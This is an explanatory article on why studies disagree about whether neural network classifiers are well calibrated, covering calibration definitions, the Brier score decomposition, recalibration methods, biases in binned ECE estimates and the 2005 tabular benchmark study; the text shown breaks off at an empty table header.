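# Are neural network classifiers well calibrated? Why studies disagree

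## What it means for predicted probabilities to be calibrated

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Neural network classifiers usually also output a probability for each class. These probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that among the cases where the classifier gives a class a probability of 0.8, about 80% belong to that class. Calibration matters when people use the probabilities to make decisions. For example, a hospital might send a scan to a physician only when the classifier gives its own answer a low probability, in which case a wrong answer with a high probability would skip review.

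Researchers disagree about whether neural networks are calibrated. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) showed that networks typically give well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two classes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cited that result and reported that it no longer held, because the deep networks of the time gave probabilities well above the share of answers that were correct. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that a still newer group gave probabilities below the share of correct answers. These studies used different networks and different data, and they did not all define calibration the same way.

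### Predicted and true probabilities

The simplest setting has two classes. Every case has an input x, such as a scan or a row of medical records, and a label y, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. A predictor is a function f that gives each input a probability f(x) that its label is 1. This should match the true probability E[y | x], which is the average label over all cases with input x, or equivalently the share of them that are positive. The true probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because two patients with identical records may have different outcomes.

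Nobody observes the true probability, since each case arrives with a single label. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, illustrate this with a meteorologist who gives a 0.7 chance of rain. Whether or not it rains that day, no one can tell if 0.7 was right. What one can do is collect all the days with a forecast of 0.7 and count how many were wet. Calibration is the condition that this count comes out right for every forecast:

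E[y | f(x) = v] = v, for every value v that the predictor outputs.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) defines a predictor as perfectly calibrated if its output satisfies this condition with probability 1.

The condition groups cases by the output f(x), whereas the true probability groups them by the input x. Very different inputs can get the same output, so calibration is a much weaker requirement than being right about each case. Even a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate, the overall share of positives, is calibrated. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) works through an example with two equally common inputs, where 90% of the cases with one input are positive and 10% of the cases with the other. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated,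 since half of all cases are positive, but it can't tell the two inputs apart. A predictor that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 is also perfectly calibrated. One that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 is miscalibrated, but it separates the two inputs as well as the true probabilities do.

Calibration also depends on the population. A classifier that gives every patient a 0.6 probability of being ill is perfectly calibrated in a clinic where 60% of patients are ill, but badly miscalibrated in one where 20% are.

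### Positive-class calibration and confidence calibration

Research on image classifiers, which may have ten or a thousand classes, mostly uses another definition. It considers only the class that the classifier predicts, the one with the highest probability. That probability is the classifier's confidence. Guo and colleagues define a classifier as perfectly calibrated if a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. With two classes, the confidence is the larger of f(x) and 1 − f(x), so it is at least 0.5.

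Even with two classes, a predictor can satisfy this definition and fail the one for the positive class. Suppose it has only two outputs, and each covers half of the cases:

| Output f(x) | Share positive | Predicted class | Confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | positive | 0.8 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 30% | negative | 0.8 | 70% |

The confidence is 0.8 for every case and 80% of predictions are correct, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated by the confidence definition. But every output is 0.1 too low as a probability of the positive class, so the average output is 0.5 although 60% of cases are positive. A hospital that added up these outputs to plan its beds would have a sixth fewer than it needed.

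The errors cancel because they have opposite signs when restated in terms of confidence. Predictions are overconfident if their average confidence is higher than the share that are correct, and underconfident if it is lower. Here the positive predictions are underconfident (0.8 against 0.9) and the negative ones are overconfident (0.8 against 0.7), so together they are neither. However, a two-class predictor that is calibrated for the positive class is always calibrated in confidence as well.

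Gupta and Ramdas give a more extreme example. A classifier predicts one disease for half of the patients and a different disease for the other half, always with confidence 0.6. The diagnosis is correct for 20% of the first group and 100% of the second. Overall accuracy is 60%, so confidence calibration is perfect, but the confidence differs from the accuracy by 0.4 in each group. Their remedy, top-label calibration, requires the confidence to match the accuracy separately for each predicted class. With two classes, this is equivalent to positive-class calibration, because the predicted class and the confidence together determine f(x).

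The effect also occurs in real networks, but it is milder. Gupta and Ramdas tested a 50-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy nearly matched the average confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Nearly 92% of all predictions had a confidence of at least 0.9, and for these the gap between accuracy and confidence was about 0.01 overall and about 0.05 for one of the classes. Across four network designs, the top-label error was often two to three times the confidence error.

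Researchers usually summarize such gaps with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute difference between predicted probability and observed frequency. The predictor in the table has an ECE of 0 for confidence and 0.1 for the positive class. On real data, researchers have to estimate the ECE, usually by grouping similar predictions into bins, and the estimate depends on how they group them. A stricter definition for problems with many classes requires the whole list of predicted probabilities to match the observed class frequencies. According to Gupta and Ramdas, this becomes infeasible to verify with as few as four or five classes, which is a practical reason why so many studies assess only confidence.

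### Proper losses and the two parts of the Brier score

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss. The loss measures how bad a prediction v is when the label is y. The two losses that matter most here are cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability given to the true label, and squared loss, which is (y − v)² and whose average over all cases is the Brier score.

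Both are proper losses, which means that their expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. For the squared loss one line of algebra is enough. If a case is positive with probability p, the expected loss of predicting v is

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p).

In the expected squared error, only the term (v − p)² depends on the prediction v, so the loss is lowest at v = p. For cross-entropy the expected loss is −p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v), and setting its derivative to zero also gives v = p. Some reasonable-looking losses are not lowest there. With the absolute difference |y − v|, the expected loss is p(1 − v) + (1 − p)v, which is lowest at v = 1 for any p above one half, so a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would do best to announce 100%.

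Cross-entropy and the squared loss differ most on confident mistakes. If the true label is assigned a probability of only 0.01, the squared loss is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. Cross-entropy is 4.6 (using natural logarithms) and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The true probabilities are calibrated, so a predictor that reached the lowest possible expected loss would be calibrated too. Real networks don't reach that minimum. Minderer and colleagues give two reasons why a network trained with a proper loss can still be miscalibrated. It may be unable to represent the true probabilities, or it may overfit, fitting chance patterns in its training data.

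A low proper loss is not evidence of good calibration either, since the loss combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. The identity above shows how. Write c for the share of positives among all cases that receive the same output as x. Applying the identity within each such group, with c in place of p, and then averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = E[(f(x) − c)²] + E[c(1 − c)].

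The calibration error is the average of (f(x) − c)². The refinement error is the average of c(1 − c), which is small when each group is almost all positive or almost all negative. For the predictor in the table, the outputs differ from c by 0.1 in both halves, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The refinement error is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is 0.15. The two errors add up to a Brier score of 0.16.

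Three predictors for the same cases show how the parts can move separately:

| Predictor | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs the base rate, 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Outputs 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Outputs 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate predictor is better calibrated than the one with outputs 0.8 and 0.2, but its Brier score is 50% higher. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a model with a lower Brier score may be worse calibrated but much better at telling cases apart.

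Every proper loss splits this way. For cross-entropy, the calibration error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the refinement error is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the label within each group. The 0.8 and 0.2 predictor has a cross-entropy of about 0.500, of which 0.032 is calibration error and 0.468 is refinement error. Published Brier scores are not always directly comparable, because some authors sum the squared differences over both classes, which doubles the score. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention, which gives the same predictor a Brier score of 0.32.

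Berta and colleagues also describe the split in more practical terms. Suppose we can replace each output f(x) with g(f(x)), where g is any function. The refinement error is the lowest expected loss we can reach this way, and the calibration error is the amount by which the loss falls to reach that minimum. In the table, the best g changes 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.3, which lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. No other g can do better, because every g must give the same value to cases that share an output.

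Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide the refinement error further into information about the outcome that is lost between input and output, and uncertainty that remains even when x is known. In their example with two inputs, a predictor that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. Lost information accounts for 0.16 of that, and the remaining 0.09 is unavoidable. Removing the 0.16 requires a different predictor, because adjusting the outputs afterwards does not recover the lost information.

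### Training, early stopping and recalibration

A two-class network computes a logit z, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 3 becomes 0.95 and a logit of −3 becomes 0.05. With more classes, the network computes one logit for each, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1.

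Training usually goes through the same data many times, and each full pass is called an epoch. The network has adjusted to these cases, so its loss on them is a poor guide to its loss on new ones. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training. They use one part, the validation set, to make choices about the model, and another part, the test set, for the final measurement.

Early stopping is one of those choices. The researcher measures the network on the validation set after each epoch and keeps the version with either the lowest loss or the fewest wrong answers, which can occur at different epochs. Two groups could therefore train the same network on the same data and report on differently calibrated models. Berta and colleagues observe that even the epoch with the lowest validation loss is a compromise, because that loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, which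 can reach their minimums at different epochs.

Recalibration leaves a trained network's weights unchanged and passes its output through a simple function fitted on held-out data. According to the scikit-learn documentation, fitting this function on the training data would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1, because a classifier performs better on the cases it was trained on. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function of almost any shape, but it overfits easily when there is little data. Platt scaling has only two parameters, a and b. It replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b), using the values that minimize cross-entropy on the held-out data.

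Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a calibration method, divides the logit z by one positive number T, the temperature, so that the new probability is σ(z/T). A logit of 3 gives 0.95 without scaling, 0.82 with T = 2, and 0.998 with T = 0.5. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards one half and corrects overconfidence, while a temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues report their results both before and after this step, because average over- or underconfidence can mask other differences between models.

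Changing the temperature T does not change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. A two-class network predicts the positive class when its probability exceeds one half, which happens exactly when z is above zero, and dividing z by a positive T does not change its sign. With more classes, dividing all logits by the same T preserves their order, so the same class still has the largest logit.

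This simplicity limits what temperature scaling can correct, as in the case of the predictor with outputs 0.8 and 0.2. Its logits are 1.39 and −1.39, and any temperature moves them symmetrically, so the two outputs always add up to 1, whereas the calibrated values, 0.9 and 0.3, add up to 1.2. Since the confidence of 0.8 equals the overall accuracy, the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy is 1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Platt scaling calibrates the predictor completely, with a of about 1.10 and b of about 0.68, because b can raise both outputs at once. It also shifts the boundary between the classes, so if the same network gave another case a probability between 0.35 and 0.5, the prediction for that case would switch from negative to positive.

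## How calibration error is estimated and why estimates disagree

Researchers cannot compute the exact ECE from a test set, because a neural network usually gives every case a slightly different output. With only one case at each output, the observed share of positives there is always 0 or 1. Researchers therefore estimate ECE by grouping similar outputs into bins, but the number of bins, their placement and the size of the test set can change which of two networks looks better calibrated.

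### Reliability diagrams and the binned ECE

Suppose a test set has n cases, and K bins divide the range from 0 to 1. Bin k contains n_k cases, with an average output p_k and a share of positives y_k. A reliability diagram plots y_k against p_k for each bin. The points of a calibrated predictor lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation, and points above the diagonal mean that the outputs are too low. The binned ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

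binned ECE = Σ (n_k / n) · |y_k − p_k|.

For confidence calibration, the formula replaces p_k with the average confidence in each bin and y_k with the share of correct predictions. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) point out in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* that this is the two-class problem with "the prediction is correct" as the positive label. The estimation problems below therefore affect both versions.

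The two diagrams can still look very different for the same predictor. For the earlier predictor with outputs 0.8 and 0.2, the positive-class diagram has two points, each 0.1 above the diagonal, while the confidence diagram has a single point on the diagonal.

Equal-width bins cover equally wide ranges of confidence, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most common choice is 15 equal-width bins. Minderer and colleagues used 100 equal-mass bins. The difference matters for accurate networks because most of their confidences are close to 1. For the CIFAR-10 network that Gupta and Ramdas tested, ten equal-width bins would put nearly all the cases into one bin and spread the rest over the others. Equal-mass bins would split the high-confidence cases among several bins.

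*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) still uses the binned estimate, but warns that opposite errors can cancel within a bin and that the averages in each bin are subject to sampling error.

### Wide bins hide error

Suppose a predictor outputs 0.62 for half of its cases and 0.68 for the other half, and that 72% of the first half and 58% of the second are positive. Each output differs from the fraction of positive cases by 0.1, so the exact ECE is 0.1. A bin from 0.6 to 0.7 contains all the cases. Their average output is 0.65 and 65% of them are positive, so the binned ECE is 0.

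*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it, because errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged within a bin. It also proves that for any set of bins, and any predictor whose output varies continuously and one-to-one with its input, some distribution of labels gives a binned error of 0 but a true error of at least 0.49. In the proof, the predictor is too high for half of each bin and too low for the other half.

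Real networks are unlikely to behave like the example above, where the cases with the higher output are positive less often. Roelofs and colleagues argue that when networks are trained with cross-entropy, observed frequency should rise steadily with the output. If it does, K equal-mass bins can understate the calibration error by at most 1/K, which is 0.067 for 15 bins and 0.01 for 100. Averaging within a bin hides at most half the range of the gap between output and frequency there. That range is no more than the bin's width plus the rise in frequency across it. Over all the bins, the widths and the rises each add up to at most 1, and each bin has a weight of 1/K.

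Kumar and colleagues also looked for hidden error in a real network, a 16-layer image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They recalibrated it with Platt scaling on 20,000 images, used 5,000 more to place equal-mass bins, and measured the error on another 25,000. The calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. They used the root of the average squared gap, and found the same pattern with the absolute gap. They concluded that earlier studies had reported recalibrated networks as better calibrated than they were. However, an estimate that rises with the number of bins does not prove hidden error, because the noise added by smaller bins can also raise the estimate.

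### Small bins create error

Binned ECE can be well above 0 even when a predictor is perfectly calibrated and its true ECE is 0. If such a predictor gives outputs very close to 0.7 on 1,000 test cases, each of 100 equal-mass bins will have 10 cases, and the expected number of positives per bin is 7. By chance, many bins will have 5, 6, 8 or 9. Binned ECE averages the absolute gap between the mean output and the fraction of positives in each bin, so bins with too many positives do not offset bins with too few. The average gap for 10 cases is 0.11, so the binned ECE will be about 0.11.

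With m cases per bin and a true probability p, the average gap is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m). Using 10 bins instead of 100 puts ten times as many cases in each bin, which cuts the gap to about a third.

| Bins | Cases per bin | Expected binned ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.42 |

In the last row, every gap is either 0.3 or 0.7, whatever the quality of the predictor.

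Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias in simulated networks whose true error was known. They built these by fitting simple curves to the outputs of ten image networks on three data sets, and then drew test sets of different sizes. The bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated networks. Equal-mass bins were consistently less biased than equal-width ones, most clearly on the data sets where confidences clustered near 1. In a separate simulation with evenly spread outputs, detecting a calibration error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 0.1 could be reliably distinguished from noise.

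The bias also affects the choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues used the binned ECE to choose among temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each output with the share of positives in its bin. Using the standard estimate with 15 equal-width bins led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true error in only 3 of 10 cases. Their alternative estimate, which uses the largest number of equal-mass bins for which the observed frequencies still rise from bin to bin, led to the same choice in 7 of 10.

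Researchers can subtract the noise from the squared version of the ECE, which averages (y_k − p_k)² over the cases. If all outputs in a bin equal p and the predictor is calibrated, chance alone makes the expected squared gap p(1 − p)/n_k. The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts y_k(1 − y_k)/(n_k − 1), whose expected value is exactly p(1 − p)/n_k, from the squared gap in each bin. They proved that with this correction, the number of test cases needed for an accurate estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it. The correction removes only the noise, so the estimate still misses errors that cancel within a bin.

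### How the number of bins can reverse a trend

Minderer and colleagues found that the noise can change whether more accurate networks appear better or worse calibrated. They compared ResNets, a common type of image network, that differed in size and in the amount and length of their initial training. After temperature scaling, ECE changed almost linearly with the share of wrong answers on ImageNet, but whether it rose or fell as that share increased depended on the number of bins.

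Their explanation is that the noise is larger for less accurate networks. Let C be the confidence of a prediction, and let A be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The gap in a bin is the average of C − A over its n_k cases. The expected square of any sample average is the square of the true average plus the variance of the sample average, so the squared gap is too large by

(1/n_k) · (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[C, A]),

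where the variances and the covariance are those within the bin. If a share α of the predictions in the bin is correct, Var[A] is α(1 − α). This is largest at α = 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. The covariance equals α(1 − α)δ, where δ is the difference in average confidence between the correct and the wrong predictions in the bin. An accurate network therefore has less bias for two reasons: its answers vary less, and its confidence is more closely related to whether it is right.

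In narrow bins, C hardly varies, and the total bias is close to K/n times the average of α(1 − α). Chatterjee and Barber (2026) derive a matching result in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. For a calibrated two-class predictor with evenly spread outputs, the estimated squared ECE is about K/(6n) instead of 0.

An invented example with 40,000 test images shows how the reversal happens. Network A is more accurate than network B but has a true gap of 0.03 everywhere, compared with 0.02 for B. For simplicity, each network's accuracy is the same in every bin.

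| Network | Accuracy | True squared error | Estimate with 100 bins | Estimate with 1,000 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 0.0032 |
| B | 75% | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.0051 |

With 100 bins, B correctly appears better calibrated. With 1,000 bins, the noise is several times larger than the true calibration errors, and A wrongly appears better calibrated because it is more accurate.

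### The exact ECE is discontinuous

More test data would reduce the noise and allow narrower bins, but even the exact ECE can change sharply when the predictions barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two equally common inputs, one with label 0 and one with label 1. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for both has an ECE of 0. Suppose the output changes to 0.5 − ε for the first input and 0.5 + ε for the second, where ε is positive but can be arbitrarily small. All cases with the lower output are now negative and all cases with the higher one are positive, so both gaps are 0.5 − ε, and so is the ECE. The ECE has risen from 0 to almost 0.5, even though the new predictions are slightly closer to the labels.

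Binning does not remove the jump. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both outputs fall into the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0. With an even number, a bin boundary at 0.5 separates them and the binned ECE is close to 0.5. Kängsepp and colleagues list 10, 15 and 20 as the usual numbers of bins. In this example, the classifier would appear perfectly calibrated with 15 bins and very poorly calibrated with 10 or 20.

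The discontinuity is closely related to a limit on how accurate any estimator can be. If all outputs are near 0.5 and every test case has a different output, the data cannot show whether half of the cases at each output are positive, which gives an ECE near 0, or whether each output has only positives or only negatives, which gives an ECE near 0.5. Chatterjee and Barber state a general version of this limit for the squared ECE, adapted from earlier work. For a predictor whose outputs cover an interval around 0.5, any estimator has an average error of at least 0.125 for some population, however large the test set. Accurate estimates therefore require an assumption, typically that the observed frequency changes smoothly with the output.

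### Smooth calibration error and distance from calibration

The smooth calibration error builds this smoothness into the measure. It is the largest value of

E[w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))]

over all weight functions w that take values between −1 and 1 and whose values at any two outputs u and v differ by at most |u − v|. Without the last condition, the best w would be 1 wherever the outputs are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, and the result would be the exact ECE. With it, w cannot switch sign between two nearly equal outputs.

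In the example with two inputs, y − f(x) is −(0.5 − ε) for the first input and 0.5 − ε for the second. Each has probability one half, so the expression equals

½ · (0.5 − ε) · [w(0.5 + ε) − w(0.5 − ε)].

The two outputs are 2ε apart, so the bracket is at most 2ε, and the smooth calibration error is ε(0.5 − ε), or about ε/2 for small ε. When ε = 0.01, the smooth calibration error is 0.0049, while the exact ECE is 0.49.

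The smooth calibration error is not on the same scale as the ECE. If all outputs are 0.1 too low, as for the predictor with outputs 0.8 and 0.2, the constant weight w = 1 is allowed and both measures give 0.1. An overconfident predictor that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 equally often, when the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2, also has an ECE of 0.1. But its two errors have opposite signs, so they add up only if w also has opposite signs at 0.1 and 0.9, where its values can differ by at most 0.8. The smooth calibration error is therefore ½ × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04.

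Błasiok and colleagues justify the measure by relating it to what they call the distance from calibration, the smallest average change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated. Formally, it is the smallest value of E|f(x) − g(x)| over all perfectly calibrated predictors g. In the example with two inputs, the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor outputs 0.5 for both, so the distance is ε for small ε. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that this distance is continuous, since changing the predictions by ε on average changes it by at most ε.

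The distance is hard to measure directly because it depends on which inputs received which outputs, and calibration tests normally use only the outputs and labels. Several distances can be consistent with the same outputs and labels. Błasiok and colleagues call the smallest the lower distance and the largest the upper distance. They proved that the smooth calibration error is between half and twice the lower distance, and that the upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower one. For example, if the lower distance is 0.0001, the upper distance is at most 0.04. No measure that uses only outputs and labels can be guaranteed to stay within a constant factor of the true distance.

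*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the exact distance is NP-hard in general, even with access to the inputs, so no known algorithm does it efficiently. It also proves that the number of test cases needed to estimate the distance grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is far too many for photographs. The smooth calibration error is much easier to compute. Błasiok and colleagues use linear programming, and *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of test cases.

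For researchers who prefer bins, Błasiok and colleagues also propose adding the width of the widest bin to the binned ECE. Apart from sampling error, the sum is an upper limit on the distance from calibration. If the binned ECE is 0.02, the distance is at most 0.087 with 15 equal-width bins and at most 0.03 with 100. The added width accounts for errors that may have cancelled within a bin. They also recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by a random amount, so that the result does not depend on whether a boundary happens to fall at, for example, exactly 0.5.

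SmoothECE, another estimator from this line of work, replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby outputs and sets the width of the averaging automatically. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that SmoothECE's diagrams don't show how well the predictor separates cases, which makes it hard to choose between recalibration methods such as histogram binning and isotonic regression.

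### Measuring how much recalibration helps

Calibration error is the loss that the best recalibration would remove, so researchers can also estimate it by recalibrating. Kängsepp and colleagues proved that computing the binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a recalibration function to the test data and averaging the distance between this function and the original outputs. The function has a slope of 1 in each bin, and its height in each bin is fitted freely. The two biases are therefore the usual risks of fitting a curve. With too few bins the function is too rigid to follow the true frequencies, and with too many it follows the noise. Kängsepp and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the function on part of the data and checks it on the rest.

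*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the test set into five parts, fits a recalibration function g on four of them, and measures how much g lowers the loss on the fifth, so g is never evaluated on the cases used to fit it. With the Brier score, the best possible g lowers the loss by exactly the average squared gap, and an imperfect g lowers it by less. On average, the estimate is therefore never above the true error, whereas noise pushes the binned ECE upwards.

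The absolute gap needs a special loss. In the two-class case, g indicates whether the output f(x) is too low or too high for each held-out case. The case contributes y − f(x) if g indicates that the output is too low and f(x) − y if g indicates that it is too high. The average of these contributions equals the exact ECE if every indicated direction is right, even if the estimated amounts are wrong. For the calibrated predictor with outputs near 0.7, g would be fitted only to noise, and the contributions would average about 0 instead of 0.11.

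To test the method, Berta, Braun and colleagues fitted a calibration curve to each of 176 two-class classifiers trained on tabular data, then drew new labels from the curves so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated the absolute gap in 69% to 98% of trials, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true absolute gap, but only 37% of the squared one.

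The advantage over ordinary binning was smaller than these figures suggest. Binned ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE on the absolute gap, and estimators that reuse the same cases ranked the eight models trained on each data set better. Many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the test provides less evidence about badly calibrated ones.

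V-ECE can also divide the ECE into overconfident and underconfident parts. For the predictor with outputs 0.8 and 0.2, each part would be 0.05.

Chatterjee and Barber's method, rankECE, needs neither bins nor a fitted function. It sorts the test cases by output, multiplies each case's y − f(x) by its neighbour's, and averages the products. If the predictor is calibrated, the two factors are independent and the products average 0. If outputs in some region are all 0.1 too low, the products there average 0.01, the squared gap. The expected value of the estimate is at most the true squared ECE.

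They tested it on four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews, and compared its estimates with a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews. Its estimates were closer to the reference value than binned estimates for all four models. Using ten bins worked well for only two of the models, and using bins of about 20 reviews each gave estimates that were too high at every sample size. But rankECE and V-ECE both estimate the exact ECE, so its discontinuity affects them too.

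### Which comparisons are affected

A network is overconfident on average if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident if its accuracy is higher. This comparison does not use bins, so binning cannot explain why Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in 2017 and Hekler and colleagues found underconfidence in 2025. With 10,000 test cases, the standard error of the difference between average confidence and accuracy is about 0.005 for a network that is right half the time, and smaller for more accurate networks.

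Comparing ECE values from different studies is much less safe. A perfectly calibrated predictor with all outputs near 0.7 would have these binned ECEs:

| Test cases | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| 40,000 | 0.007 | 0.018 |

These values are lower for networks whose confidences are mostly near 1. For outputs of 0.99, they are about a fifth as large. An ECE of 0.15 on 10,000 cases is clear evidence of miscalibration under any of these settings, but a difference between 0.02 in one study and 0.03 in another may come entirely from differences in their test sets and bins.

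Comparisons of calibration error are least reliable after temperature scaling. Scaling removes most of the average over- or underconfidence, which can be detected with any number of bins. The remaining error is small, so noise in the estimate matters most here. The error may also change sign within a bin, in which case it partly cancels out and the estimate misses it.

Studies of how calibration varies with accuracy need to check which way their estimates are biased. Noise raises the estimated ECE of less accurate networks more, so it can make more accurate networks look better calibrated. Noise cannot make them look worse calibrated, but wide bins might, if they hide more of the calibration error of less accurate networks. Minderer and colleagues guard against both biases by comparing networks on accuracy and ECE together and by repeating their analysis with different bins, the Brier score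 and cross-entropy.

Theoretical guarantees are also hard to compare with experiments because the two often use different measures. In their 2023 work on proper losses, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues link the smooth calibration error to how much a smooth adjustment of the outputs could lower the loss, while most experiments report a binned ECE. A predictor can have a very small smooth calibration error and a large ECE. In the example with two inputs, the values are 0.0049 and 0.49. A high ECE in an experiment therefore does not necessarily contradict a theorem that guarantees a small smooth calibration error.

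## Networks on binary tabular problems: the 2005 study and its successors

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems. The data were tabular, with each case a row of attributes such as a person's age and occupation. The neural networks in their diagrams were well calibrated without recalibration. But they had chosen those networks for their calibration from a larger set they trained, so the result is weaker evidence about a typical network than later citations suggest.

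### Ten methods on eight problems

| Problem | Content | Attributes | Test cases | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | income from census data | 14 | 35,222 | 25% |
| COV_TYPE | largest class of forest cover against the rest | 54 | 25,000 | 36% |
| LETTER.P1 | the letter O against all others | 16 | 14,000 | 3% |
| LETTER.P2 | letters A–M against N–Z | 16 | 14,000 | 53% |
| MEDIS | medical data | 63 | 8,199 | 11% |
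| MG | medical data | 124 | 12,807 | 17% |
| SLAC | particle physics | 59 | 25,000 | 50% |
| HS | one type of soybean field in aerial images | 200 | 4,366 | 24% |

The ten methods included neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines (SVMs), naive Bayes and nearest neighbours. The other five used decision trees: single trees, bagged trees, random forests, boosted trees and boosted stumps. The authors trained many versions of each method, including networks of many sizes, on the same 4,000 cases per problem. They used another 1,000 cases to recalibrate each model with Platt scaling and with isotonic regression.

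They judged calibration by eye, from reliability diagrams for the positive class with ten equal-width bins, and reported no ECE. The test sets were mostly large enough for this. Even the smallest, HS, would have about 440 cases in each bin if the outputs were evenly spread, and chance would then move a point by about 0.02 at most on average. The diagram for LETTER.P1 is less reliable, because only about 420 of its test cases are positive and a network that recognizes the letter O well puts almost every case in the lowest or highest bin. The points in between then rest on very few cases, though they look just as important in the diagram.

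In the reliability diagrams, the networks' points lay close to the diagonal, and recalibration seemed to help slightly on COV_TYPE alone. Logistic regression and bagged trees gave similar diagrams.

Unlike the deep networks that later became known for overconfidence, boosted trees, boosted stumps and SVMs were underconfident. Their outputs clustered in the middle of the range, so cases with fairly high outputs were positive more often than the outputs indicated, and cases with fairly low outputs were positive less often. This gives the reliability diagram an S shape, which boosted trees showed on seven of the eight problems.

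Naive Bayes was overconfident. It treats the attributes as independent within each class, so it counts overlapping evidence more than once. Suppose the classes are equally common and one attribute makes a case four times as likely to be positive as negative, a probability of 0.8. If a second attribute duplicates the first, the probability should stay at 0.8, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds by four again and outputs 16/17, or about 0.94.

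Random forests were well calibrated on some problems but had a milder S shape on five. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana attribute the S shape to averaging. If a case has a true probability of 0, the forest outputs 0 only if every tree does, so an error in any tree can only raise the average. Similarly, when the true probability is near 1, errors can only lower it.

The 2005 study attributes the networks' good calibration to their output layer. A network with a single sigmoid output is a linear classifier on top of its hidden units, so its sigmoid does much the same job as Platt scaling does for an SVM. This can't be a sufficient explanation, since the deep networks that were overconfident in 2017 also computed their probabilities from logits.

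### Losses before and after recalibration

The study also measured squared error and cross-entropy on the test sets, averaged over five trials per problem. The results are in bar charts without printed values, but the text describes the direction of the changes.

| Method | Diagram before recalibration | Effect of recalibration on the losses |
|---|---|---|
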